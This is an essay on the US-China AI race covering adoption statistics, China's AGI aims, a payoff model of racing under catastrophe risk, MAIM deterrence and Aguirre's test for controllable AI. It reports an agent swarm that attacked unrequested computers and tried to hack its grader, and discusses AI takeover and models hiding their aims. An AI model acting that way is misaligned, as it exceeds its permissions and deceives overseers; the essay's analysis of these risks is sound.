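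The first reason looks weaker now. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute notes in the DigiChina collection that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. Some large banks were aiming for about 30% growth in lending to innovative companies, and several AI developers and chip makers had sold shares to the public. Bank loans suit slow projects less well than venture capital does, because a borrower has to start repaying before the project has earned anything.

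Singer's second reason has held up better, and some Chinese experts agree with it in substance. Zhu Keli, who heads the China Institute of New Economy, told Xinhua that mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics could adopt AI first because their problems are clear and the savings can be measured. He wants schools, hospitals and government offices to move more slowly.

The official adoption figures reported since then appear to conflict. China's planning agency, the NDRC, says AI has "penetrated" more than 80% of key industries. Two days after Xinhua published that figure, Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) quoted an industry ministry official who put adoption among larger manufacturers at just over 30%. Both figures could be right if the NDRC counts an industry as soon as some of its firms use AI, while the ministry counts individual firms. The lower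 figure is probably the better guide to how far AI has spread. Adoption may not be rising fast, because a ministry official had already put it above 30% in July, though that figure covered industrial firms in general.

Consumer use has grown faster. China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population, according to official statistics reported by Huanqiu. By the middle of 2026 the total had passed 700 million and 50% of the population, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). But these totals count uses that do little for national power, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe. Among users, 76% said they ask AI questions, and only 38% use it to work on text.

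The best evidence of economic gains comes from individual companies. Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026) reports that the telecoms manufacturer ZTE runs more than 80 AI agents at its Nanjing plant. Every night, one agent reads the next day's production orders, works out which materials the lines will need most and has them moved closer before the morning shift. ZTE says this has helped cut the distance travelled to collect materials from more than 400 kilometres a month to about 160. This is a real industrial improvement of a familiar kind, and a manager could overrule the agent or switch it off. But the figure comes from the company through state media, and shorter trips to collect materials don't necessarily make the product cheaper. Xinhua itself mentions doubts about whether agents will bring reliable returns.

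So far, the evidence for premise 1 is stronger for individual factories than for the national economy. None of the official figures measures how much AI has added to China's output. Ding's historical account suggests that this is normal at an early stage, since general-purpose technologies take decades to deliver their economic benefits. This delay also means that a government cannot yet cite national growth as proof that its strategy works.

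### American exports and the Genesis Mission

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a month before AI Plus. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the plan's opening claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The plan's proposals include fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon, but it has no equivalent of China's 90% target.

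The plan emphasises adoption abroad more. The Commerce Department is to invite groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". A country that buys such a package pays American firms for years, follows their technical standards and depends on the US government's goodwill for spare parts and upgrades.

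How long this advantage lasts depends on which part of the package the customer buys. A company can switch AI models in an afternoon, but replacing a data centre takes much longer. Chinese firms compete hardest on models. VandeHei reports that in September 2026, five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose between models, came from Chinese companies. Nvidia's chips, though, are still far better than China's. Xi Jinping is also looking for customers abroad. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, he promoted open-source technology and challenged American influence over AI rules, according to AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026).

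The American and Chinese strategies therefore overlap. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another DigiChina contributor, finds that both governments treat AI as central to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and use, and favour open models despite the risks. They differ most over the role of the state. American officials mainly want to remove obstacles, whereas Chinese officials also want to steer investment and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

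The American programme closest to AI Plus is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data on one platform. Researchers will use it to train models for particular sciences and to build agents that propose hypotheses and automate experiments. The order also required the department to identify at least 20 challenges for the platform to address, in areas such as fusion, new materials, biotechnology and semiconductors. A researcher looking for a better battery material, for instance, could have a model rank thousands of candidates, send the best to a robotic laboratory and feed the results back into the model.

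Aguirre proposed something similar when he urged Washington to fund AI for science instead of a crash project to build AGI. But the Genesis Mission does not replace the pursuit of AGI, which private companies continue regardless. Part of the mission is also hard to classify as narrow AI. A model that predicts the properties of materials is narrow, but an agent that can plan and run research in many sciences is much more general. If that agent could also do AI research, it would contribute to the feedback loop that forecasters expect to lead to superintelligence.

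### The dispute over China's aims

VandeHei sums up a common view in Washington that Americans want the most powerful AI, while Chinese officials want AI everywhere under state control. Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, calls the Chinese approach "adoption over AGI". CSET and Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* reply that China wants both. Neither side disputes that China emphasizes adoption, but they disagree about how much the Chinese state also values AGI.

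AI Plus does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out, but this proves little about whether China seeks AGI, because one would not expect an adoption policy to include a plan for frontier research. Hegseth's January memorandum does not mention AGI either, yet it orders the armed forces to use models from companies that openly pursue it. The State Council also included some support for research in AI Plus, backing "multi-path technology exploration" and encouraging scientists to explore AI's "uncharted territories", much as Xi did in a 2018 speech to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership.

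Jamestown makes the opposite mistake when it calls the 2027 and 2030 targets "AGI-linked", because China could meet them with phones, cars and agents that exist today.

A stronger argument concerns computing power. Companies train the largest models by running enormous numbers of advanced chips together for months. A government rushing to build AGI this way would probably give the country's best chips to one or two developers. Transformer finds no concerted Chinese effort to concentrate chips like this.

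China's 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026 to guide policy until 2030, provides for "nationwide integrated monitoring and scheduling of computing power". Schaefer explains that the purpose is to send work to data centres with spare capacity. The planners also hope to cut costs for small firms. This would spread computing power among many users rather than concentrate it on one model. The Plan also includes feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters". A decision to build those for a single developer would be much stronger evidence of a state race to AGI than the scheduling system is.

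CSET answers the computing argument well by pointing out that Chinese researchers are trying several routes to AGI, some of which might need fewer chips than the American one. One route imitates the structure of the brain, and another links brains to computers. A third is embodied AI, which several leading Chinese scientists consider the most promising because a robot can learn continuously from the physical world. China's failure to concentrate its chips is therefore evidence against a state-led race using the American method, but not against an interest in AGI. The variety of routes also suggests that Chinese officials have not settled on a method, which would be unusual in a crash programme.

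Spending is weak evidence of whether China seeks AGI. Zhipu, one of China's leading developers, has raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Chinese developers have less capital and, because of American export controls, fewer advanced chips, so their spending reflects what they can afford as much as what they want. They also get a lot for their money, as VandeHei puts the best Chinese models only about half a year behind the American ones.

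The speeches are even more ambiguous, since both sides quote the same one, which Xi gave at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. Rinehart emphasizes the official headline, which called for an "application-oriented approach", and Xi's interest in upgrading traditional industries. The Jamestown Foundation points to his call for advances in basic theory and his wish to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". It treats this as a "tacit endorsement" of AGI, although Xi did not use the term in the passages it quotes. A leader who wants better chips, theory and factories might say all of this without having any view about AGI.

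The best evidence for Jamestown and CSET's view is that Chinese governments have funded AGI research. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human. In 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths toward AGI" through embodied and brain-inspired systems. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the city of Shanghai later set up their own programmes. The state does therefore support AGI research, though nobody has shown that this support is large.

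Other items on Jamestown's list are less convincing. In 2023 Inner Mongolia and Anhui each hosted a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition", and Anhui's attracted more than 300 teams. These events were about applying AI, as their name suggests. Whether they count as AGI projects depends on how one translates the Chinese word for "general".

### One sentence in the Five-Year Plan

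The Five-Year Plan uses the same word. In Euclera's English translation, the state will encourage innovation in several kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The translator added "actively". The Chinese original, which the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* reproduces, has only the verb "explore".

The Chinese term is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* can mean either "general" or "general-purpose". Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina collection, prefers "general-purpose AI", which describes the range of a system's uses without implying human-level ability. On that reading, today's chatbots may already qualify. But the state news agency Xinhua chose the stronger translation in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development*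 (2026), which includes the phrase "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". The Beijing institute also has the term in its Chinese name, and it is certainly aiming for more than another chatbot.

The ambiguity has confused even specialists. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the Plan the first important national policy document to mention AGI. But the same Chinese characters already appear in the government's 2017 AI plan, in a phrase about mathematical models and theory. Jamestown quotes that phrase as an early sign of interest in AGI, but then writes that policy in those years did not use the term.

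The context suggests that "general AI" means something closer to AGI. In the sentence after the one about general AI, the planners promise to develop "general-purpose large language models" alongside models for particular industries, and they treat such models as something China already has. If general AI meant the same thing, they would not need to explore pathways towards it. They probably meant something more capable than current models, but they did not define it, and nothing in the sentence about general AI implies superhuman ability.

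Readers can easily overrate a second passage, which sounds more ambitious. The planners list "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system" as a scientific goal, but they put it under brain science, next to treatments for brain diseases. The separate entry for AI covers chips, software, algorithms, data and security, but not general intelligence.

The Plan mentions AI 52 times but gives general AI half a sentence, with no deadline, budget or responsible agency. The government's annual work report for 2026 does not mention general AI. Costigan concludes that officials consider AGI a worthwhile long-term research aim but do not want to stake the country's future on it. Her reading fits the documents better than either Jamestown's claim that AGI is a "top-priority project" or the view that China isn't interested in it.

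### What Chinese companies want

Chinese companies speak much more openly about AGI than their government does. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has publicly said he hopes to create it. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, went further in September 2025, calling AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the "ultimate goal". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, although Wu at least is an exception.

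These statements do not show what the state wants. Jamestown uses Wu's words as evidence that the "Party-state" considers general intelligence attainable and necessary, but Wu also has commercial reasons to promise superintelligence, such as selling shares and recruiting researchers. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale who also wrote for DigiChina, describes a looser relationship, in which officials make it profitable for firms to follow national priorities but don't tell them which models to build. The incentives include cheap electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips and a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing.

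Firms' ambitions to build AGI can be dangerous even if the state does not share them. The Five-Year Plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical methods on state-funded projects, so DeepSeek or Alibaba could use public support to work towards AGI without any official ordering it. An American company can do much the same with Pentagon contracts. In both countries, a government that wants only narrow applications may therefore help fund the development of AGI.

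The Chinese government could probably stop its companies more easily than the American government could, if it saw a reason to. Until recently its public worries were mostly about threats to the Party. In September 2026 China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could be used for "cognitive warfare against China" and endanger political and ideological security. VandeHei took this as a sign that Beijing does not much fear an AI that escapes human control. But two months later the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. Some readers took the article as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and it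 did not call for slowing down.

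## Why winning a race to superintelligence may not pay

A government can fear losing control of AI and still build it if it fears a rival's AI more. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out an American pause for this reason. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. He would be wrong if premise 2 were certain, because the winner would lose control too and a second programme would only add to the danger. But few people are certain of it, and for a government that thinks loss of control is merely possible, whether to race depends on how likely that loss is, how much a second racer adds to the risk and what a lead is worth.

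### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark argues against racing because he thinks companies will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He expects machines far more capable than people to follow, and these would take over by default, whoever built them. His argument does not depend on when AGI arrives, as long as it arrives before anyone knows how to control it.

Tegmark gives two technical reasons for expecting control to come late. First, most alignment work trains models not to say harmful things, which may only teach them to hide their aims. Second, the most capable systems combine a language model with long-term memory, software tools and other programs, and research on controlling such combinations had barely begun in 2024. Tegmark challenged companies to publish a plan for control. He reasoned that a company with a real plan would gain by sharing it, because a company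 that lost the race would much rather the winner's AI stayed under control.

Amodei, whom Tegmark was answering, has since provided some of the best evidence for Tegmark's prediction. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He adds that similar, milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

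Such an incident makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as speculation. But it doesn't show that developers will fail to control a superintelligence, since they can study what went wrong and try to fix it.

Tegmark's prediction about China is less certain. He thinks an American race virtually guarantees a Chinese one, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety. Bessent could agree and still reply that China will race whatever the United States does. Tegmark answers that Chinese leaders have as much to lose from an uncontrollable AI as anyone else. That argument holds only if they believe in the danger, and *Qiushi*'s warning is at most an early sign that they do. It is also unclear how hard China is racing, since the China analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that its policymakers want applications, not AGI.

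Tegmark's argument applies even to someone who fears permanent dictatorship more than extinction. An AI that obeys nobody cannot defend a democracy, so the value of an American win still depends on how likely the United States is to stay in control of the AI.

### The case for a democratic lead

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would take the lead in AI. Under his plan, AI would give the coalition military superiority, and countries that supported it would receive a share of the benefits. Eventually even its worst adversaries would do better to accept that offer than to keep competing. He thought a temporary lead might be enough for this to work.

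Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military argument more fully the same year in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. A state with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, each better than any human. If they worked on weapons, they might make a century of military progress in less than ten years.

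Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in. The coalition had roughly the same number of troops and tanks, but its technology was 20 or 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks.

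The coalition, however, had already built its weapons, trained with them and shipped them to the Gulf. Bauschard (2026) similarly argues in *The Race to What?* that AI-driven drones need minerals, factories, energy and organised military units as well as software. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would also solve robotics, and that robot factories would then multiply rapidly. He may be right, but building the factories takes time, which a rival can use to catch up or to attack.

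Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and an enemy that has them would be harder to defeat. Aschenbrenner thinks a state with superintelligence could locate the quietest submarines, sabotage missiles on the ground with tiny drones and shoot down any missiles the enemy still launched. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei adds that AI might manipulate the people who operate the weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. He concedes that perhaps none of this is feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

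The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reply that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, so cyberattacks could not easily disrupt them. A disarming strike also has to succeed almost completely, and the attacker could not rehearse it. Destroying 98% of an arsenal of 500 warheads would still leave ten. A cautious leader with superintelligence might therefore not dare to attempt such a strike.

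Aschenbrenner and Amodei both think losing the race would be so bad because a dictatorship would win it. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to obey. Robots would not refuse, and Aschenbrenner fears they could make a dictatorship permanent. Amodei shares this fear and also worries about democracies, where a handful of people might be able to operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. If a democracy won the race but became a dictatorship this way, winning would be worth much less to it.

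Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that it will remain a weapon under human control. This is not quite fair, because Amodei considers both outcomes in the passage Bauschard quotes. He writes that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that they could dominate democracies militarily even if they avoided those risks. His argument is weaker where he trusts American companies to prevent the risks, given the incident he describes in the same essay.

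### How long a lead would last

A lead gives a decisive advantage only if it lasts long enough to use. Amodei expects a lasting lead because AI that speeds up AI research may let the leader keep pulling ahead. Aschenbrenner thinks that if this process is fast enough, AI could go from roughly human-level to far beyond it in a few months.

Arbel and Tokson doubt this because knowledge of how to build AI spreads. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but releasing it showed that the approach could succeed. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic says three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more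 than 16 million exchanges with its models.

AI that improves AI does not necessarily change this. Suppose that the leader is six months ahead when AI doubles its speed of research. Over the next six months, its lead grows to what used to be a year of progress. But then the rival reaches the point where the leader sped up, and it speeds up too, so it is still six months behind. METR found about a doubling at Anthropic in October. A six-month lead would be decisive only if the acceleration were much greater or the leader stopped its rival from following. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lasting victory would require conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. Americans who want to win the race may not support any of these actions.

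Some technological leads do last for decades. Arbel and Tokson themselves cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, which depend on factories and manufacturing skill that is hard to copy. This supports Amodei's emphasis on chips. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that if the United States and its allies stopped distillation and the evasion of export controls, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Aschenbrenner accepted that secrets leak, and wanted AI companies to tighten security before China stole their methods or models.

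He also argues that a long lead would make development safer. Developers might need to stop for six months at a dangerous moment, or move much of their computing power from improving a model to checking it. They could "cash in" part of a two-year lead to do this, but would probably rush ahead if they led by only two months. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for China accepting rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

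This is a better argument for having a lead than for racing to get one. The leader would have to go fast for years and then voluntarily slow down when victory seemed closest. Its rival might also act before receiving the offer. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if they thought American companies were close to AGI. A longer lead would leave more time for safety work, but it would also give China more reason to act before it was too late.

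### A worked example

A simple game with illustrative payoffs shows where the two sides disagree. Two states each choose whether to race or refrain. Winning is worth +10, losing is worth −10, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to each state. If neither races, both get 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Any race, whether by one state or both, ends in catastrophe with probability *p*.

A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so it can expect 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. This is positive only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. If both race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out and each can expect −100*p*. A state that refrains while its rival races either loses or suffers the catastrophe, and can expect −10 − 90*p*.

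| Risk of catastrophe | Both refrain | Race alone | Both race | Refrain while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (an ordinary arms race) | 0 | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| 5% | 0 | +4.5 | −5 | −14.5 |
| 20% | 0 | −12 | −20 | −28 |
| 20% with one racer, 35% with two | 0 | −12 | −35 | −28 |

In an ordinary arms race, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets +10 instead of 0 if the rival refrains, and 0 instead of −10 if the rival races. Racing is still the better choice when *p* is 5%, but the result is a prisoner's dilemma, because both states race and get −5 each when they would have got 0 if both had refrained.

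When *p* is 20%, a state's best choice depends on its rival. If the rival refrains, the state does better to refrain too, but if the rival races, the state loses 20 by racing and 28 by staying out. With these numbers, restraint is stable only if each state thinks the other is more than 40% likely to refrain. If *p* were 10%, each would have to be more than 90% sure.

Aschenbrenner doubts that such trust could last, based on a comparison with nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the superpowers could cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so a cheat who secretly built some more would gain little. In a world with no nuclear weapons, a cheat who built a few would gain enormously. An agreement not to build superintelligence resembles the second case if a few months' lead is decisive. But the comparison holds only if the cheat could control what it built, and if *p* is high,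 the cheat would mostly endanger itself.

Talk of a race can also destroy trust. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma, in which each side invests to protect itself and the other sees that investment as a threat. Officials who announce a race may therefore push a rival into racing, even if it had mainly wanted better factories.

In the table's last row, the second racer makes the race more dangerous, perhaps because both sides skip tests to stay ahead. Once the risk with two racers exceeds 28%, joining the race is worse than staying out, so restraint is best whatever the rival does. Racing would then be a mistake even if Bessent is right that China won't pause.

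These results depend on the values assigned to a lead and to a catastrophe. If losing means permanent dictatorship, a state might count winning as +50 and losing as −50. Racing alone would then be worthwhile at any *p* below a third, and at 20% racing would again be the better choice whatever its rival did. If a catastrophe means human extinction and counts as −1,000, and winning is again worth +10, racing alone is worthwhile only when *p* is below about 1%. Tegmark in effect sets *p* close to 100%, so for him the value of a lead hardly matters. Aschenbrenner also takes the risks of superintelligence seriously, but he puts a very high value on a lead.

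Amodei would object to treating *p* as a fixed number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice, and writes that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei's view also implies that *p* is lower for careful developers than for careless ones. If *p* were 5% for an American project and 20% for a Chinese one, the United States could expect about −12 from racing against China and −28 from leaving the race to China. It should then race, provided the competition did not make its own developers careless. However, a close race leaves developers little time to be careful.

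### Slowing down by the length of the lead

By September 2026 Amodei wanted the leading companies to slow down. He had two reasons, the swarm incident and the faster progress since the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He does not want to stop training models, but to give developers enough time to make each one safe and outsiders enough time to check. His plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

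1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, access like that of an employee, so that they can verify its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side is complying.

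According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that the democracies can slow down without China only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. This is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of using up a lead. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But by VandeHei's account, the best Chinese models are only about half a year behind, so the lead is too short for even a one-year delay. The United States would have to lengthen its lead, or China would have to slow down as well.

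Amodei wants Washington to pursue safety talks with China, but also to stop selling it powerful chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling. These restrictions make the talks harder. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. Anthropic argued in May that a long lead would help its efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. A lead might persuade them to talk, but restraint in the game above depends on trust, which export controls do little to create.

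There are some signs of interest in coordination. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. In a November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Governments can use a hotline to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but not to check whether the other side is secretly racing to build superintelligence.

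Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably to the September plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but does not trust the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race. A slowdown designed by the leading companies might well protect their position, which is a good reason for governments to set the pace, though governments would face the same six-month problem.

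### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state may have reason to hold back even if it neither fears its own AI nor trusts its rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a state whose rival is close to superintelligence. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may gain a "strategic monopoly" on power and be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. In both cases, the threatened state has a reason to sabotage the project while it still can. If every state expects such sabotage, none should try to build superintelligence.

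The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. The sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and end with strikes on data centres. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

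In the game, racing alone was worth +4.5 at a *p* of 5%, so a state that thought the risk was that small had no selfish reason to refrain. Now suppose its rival may sabotage the project, and that successful sabotage would leave the racer with a payoff of −5. Racing alone is no longer worthwhile if sabotage is more than about 47% likely to succeed. This gives the racer a reason to refrain even if it doesn't believe premise 2, as long as it believes its rival is able and willing to attack.

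*Superintelligence Strategy* still supports competition in other areas of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to adopt AI-enabled weapons, bring AI carefully into military command and make advanced chips at home, so that a crisis over Taiwan does not cut off the supply. They also want governments to keep chips and powerful models away from terrorists. A state that followed this advice would compete hard in applied AI but refuse to build superintelligence unilaterally, as the separation argument recommends.

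The nuclear comparison is weakest on timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after a visible attack, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) a state has to strike before the harm occurs, based on its spies' judgment of a rival's AI system.

Those spies would have a hard job. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what it is computing, and from outside, an attempt at superintelligence might look like training for the next chatbot. A new method is even harder to spot. Competitors learned that o1's approach worked at scale only when OpenAI released the model. Spies inside a company could learn more, but if a few months can be decisive, they would have to report quickly and accurately. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, listing surveillance of rival projects among the "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and have no purely technical fix.

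An attack on a rival's AI project could escalate even if the intelligence behind it is accurate. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an act of war between nuclear powers. Covert sabotage is less provocative, but a government that recognises it may retaliate, and engineers who mistake it for an ordinary fault will repair the damage and carry on. If the data centre also serves banks, hospitals and the armed forces, the country attacked could mistake a strike on one AI project for the start of a general war.

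Aschenbrenner foresees the same attacks on computing clusters but counts them among the worst dangers of the race. He expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous", at least at first. MAIM is supposed to turn those incentives into a reason for restraint, which can work only if both sides know beforehand what would provoke an attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter any "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", but each government would have to decide for itself what counts as one. METR found that AI accounted for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. A Chinese official could see that as the start of a bid for superintelligence, or as a company that has learned to write software faster. American officials would face the same question if China built the ultra-large computing clusters that its planners are studying. AI also improves in small steps, and no single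 step may seem worth a war. A government may attack an ordinary commercial project if it sets its red line too low, or wait until sabotage no longer works if it sets the line too high.

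## Whether a state can have narrow AI without building general AI

Premise 3 is that a state can get the AI it wants without crossing the red line around superintelligence. If it can't, the red line doesn't help the state. Critics attack this premise more than the others because armed forces and companies increasingly buy general-purpose models, which developers also hope to turn into AGI. Aguirre responds that generality endangers human control only in combination with other properties.

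### Where autonomy, generality and capability meet

Aguirre's test has three parts. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person's input or approval. Generality is how many kinds of task it can do, including those its developers never trained it for. Capability, which he calls intelligence, is how well it does them. He calls a system "full" AGI only if it has all three at or above the level of top human experts, a threshold that no single person meets.

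Generality makes a system harder to predict and therefore harder to control. A strong chess program makes moves that nobody expects, but it only plays chess. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained to predict text, acquired abilities that its developers had not planned. If a system also acts autonomously, there is no person who might catch a surprising action before it happens. The more capable the system, the more damage such an action can do and the harder it may be to stop.

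The online chapter on tools in Keep The Future Human gives examples of AI with only one of the three properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable. Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and need "major efforts to manage". Aguirre argues that developers should not build systems with all three, and should take enormous care as they get close. He compares systems with all three to a pet tiger and the rest to a chainsaw, which can maim its owner but doesn't make plans.

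He also wants a guarantee for any tool that acts by itself, meaning a stated probability that the tool will fail and a good reason to believe that figure. Engineers provide this in other safety-critical fields, but no developer can yet do so for a large language model.

### Five cases

Aguirre gives no scale for the three properties, so the ratings below are rough judgments.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Capability |
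|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Low | Low | Superhuman at one task |
| Drone that chooses its own targets | High | Low | Modest |
| Chatbot | Low | High | High on many tasks |
| Model that finds software flaws | Depends on its use | High in the best current example | Very high in its field |
| Agent that does AI research | High | Uncertain | High and rising |

A protein-structure predictor such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold works out a protein's folded shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It is clearly narrow AI, and nobody expects it to resist a shutdown. Narrow tools can still do great harm. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described reversing the scoring of a model that steered drug designers away from toxic molecules. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve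 agent VX. A person would still have to make the poison, so the danger comes from the user, and governments already have laws against chemical weapons.

**A drone that chooses its own targets** may kill the wrong people, and nobody can call it back if the enemy has jammed its radio link. But it can only fly, search and attack, and it stops when its battery runs out. The danger is an ordinary military one, although thousands of these drones facing an enemy's could start an escalation that neither government wanted. The rating would change if a general-purpose model flew the drone or commanded a fleet.

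A chatbot is general and very capable, but it responds only when asked, and the user decides what to do with the answer. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and the companies that run these systems can switch them off, so a general system can be controllable. A controllable system can still be dangerous. Someone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find and pay a team of chemists willing to break the law, and Keep The Future Human warns that a capable and obedient AI could replace that team.

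A developer can also turn a chatbot into an agent without changing the model, by connecting it to a web browser, letting it run programs and telling it to continue until the job is done. This changes the rating, so Aguirre's test works for a system in use but not for a model on its own. That makes the test harder to use for a government that wants to approve models before their release.

A model that finds software flaws can be a specialised program, but the best-known one in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos, is a general-purpose model that is extremely good at this work. People stay in charge if it reads a bank's code and an engineer approves each repair. But if a spy agency lets it navigate a foreign network on its own, it is autonomous, general and highly capable at once, and the agency may get the most value from using it this way.

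**An agent that does AI research** exposes a gap in Aguirre's test, which rates a system by its own properties and not by what it produces. Suppose a company builds an agent that can only design, run and compare experiments on AI models. The agent would be autonomous and capable but not general, so it would have two of the test's three properties. But the model it helps to build might have all three. A state that wants to avoid superintelligence would therefore have to treat AI research as a special case, even if the agent doing it is narrow.

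### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

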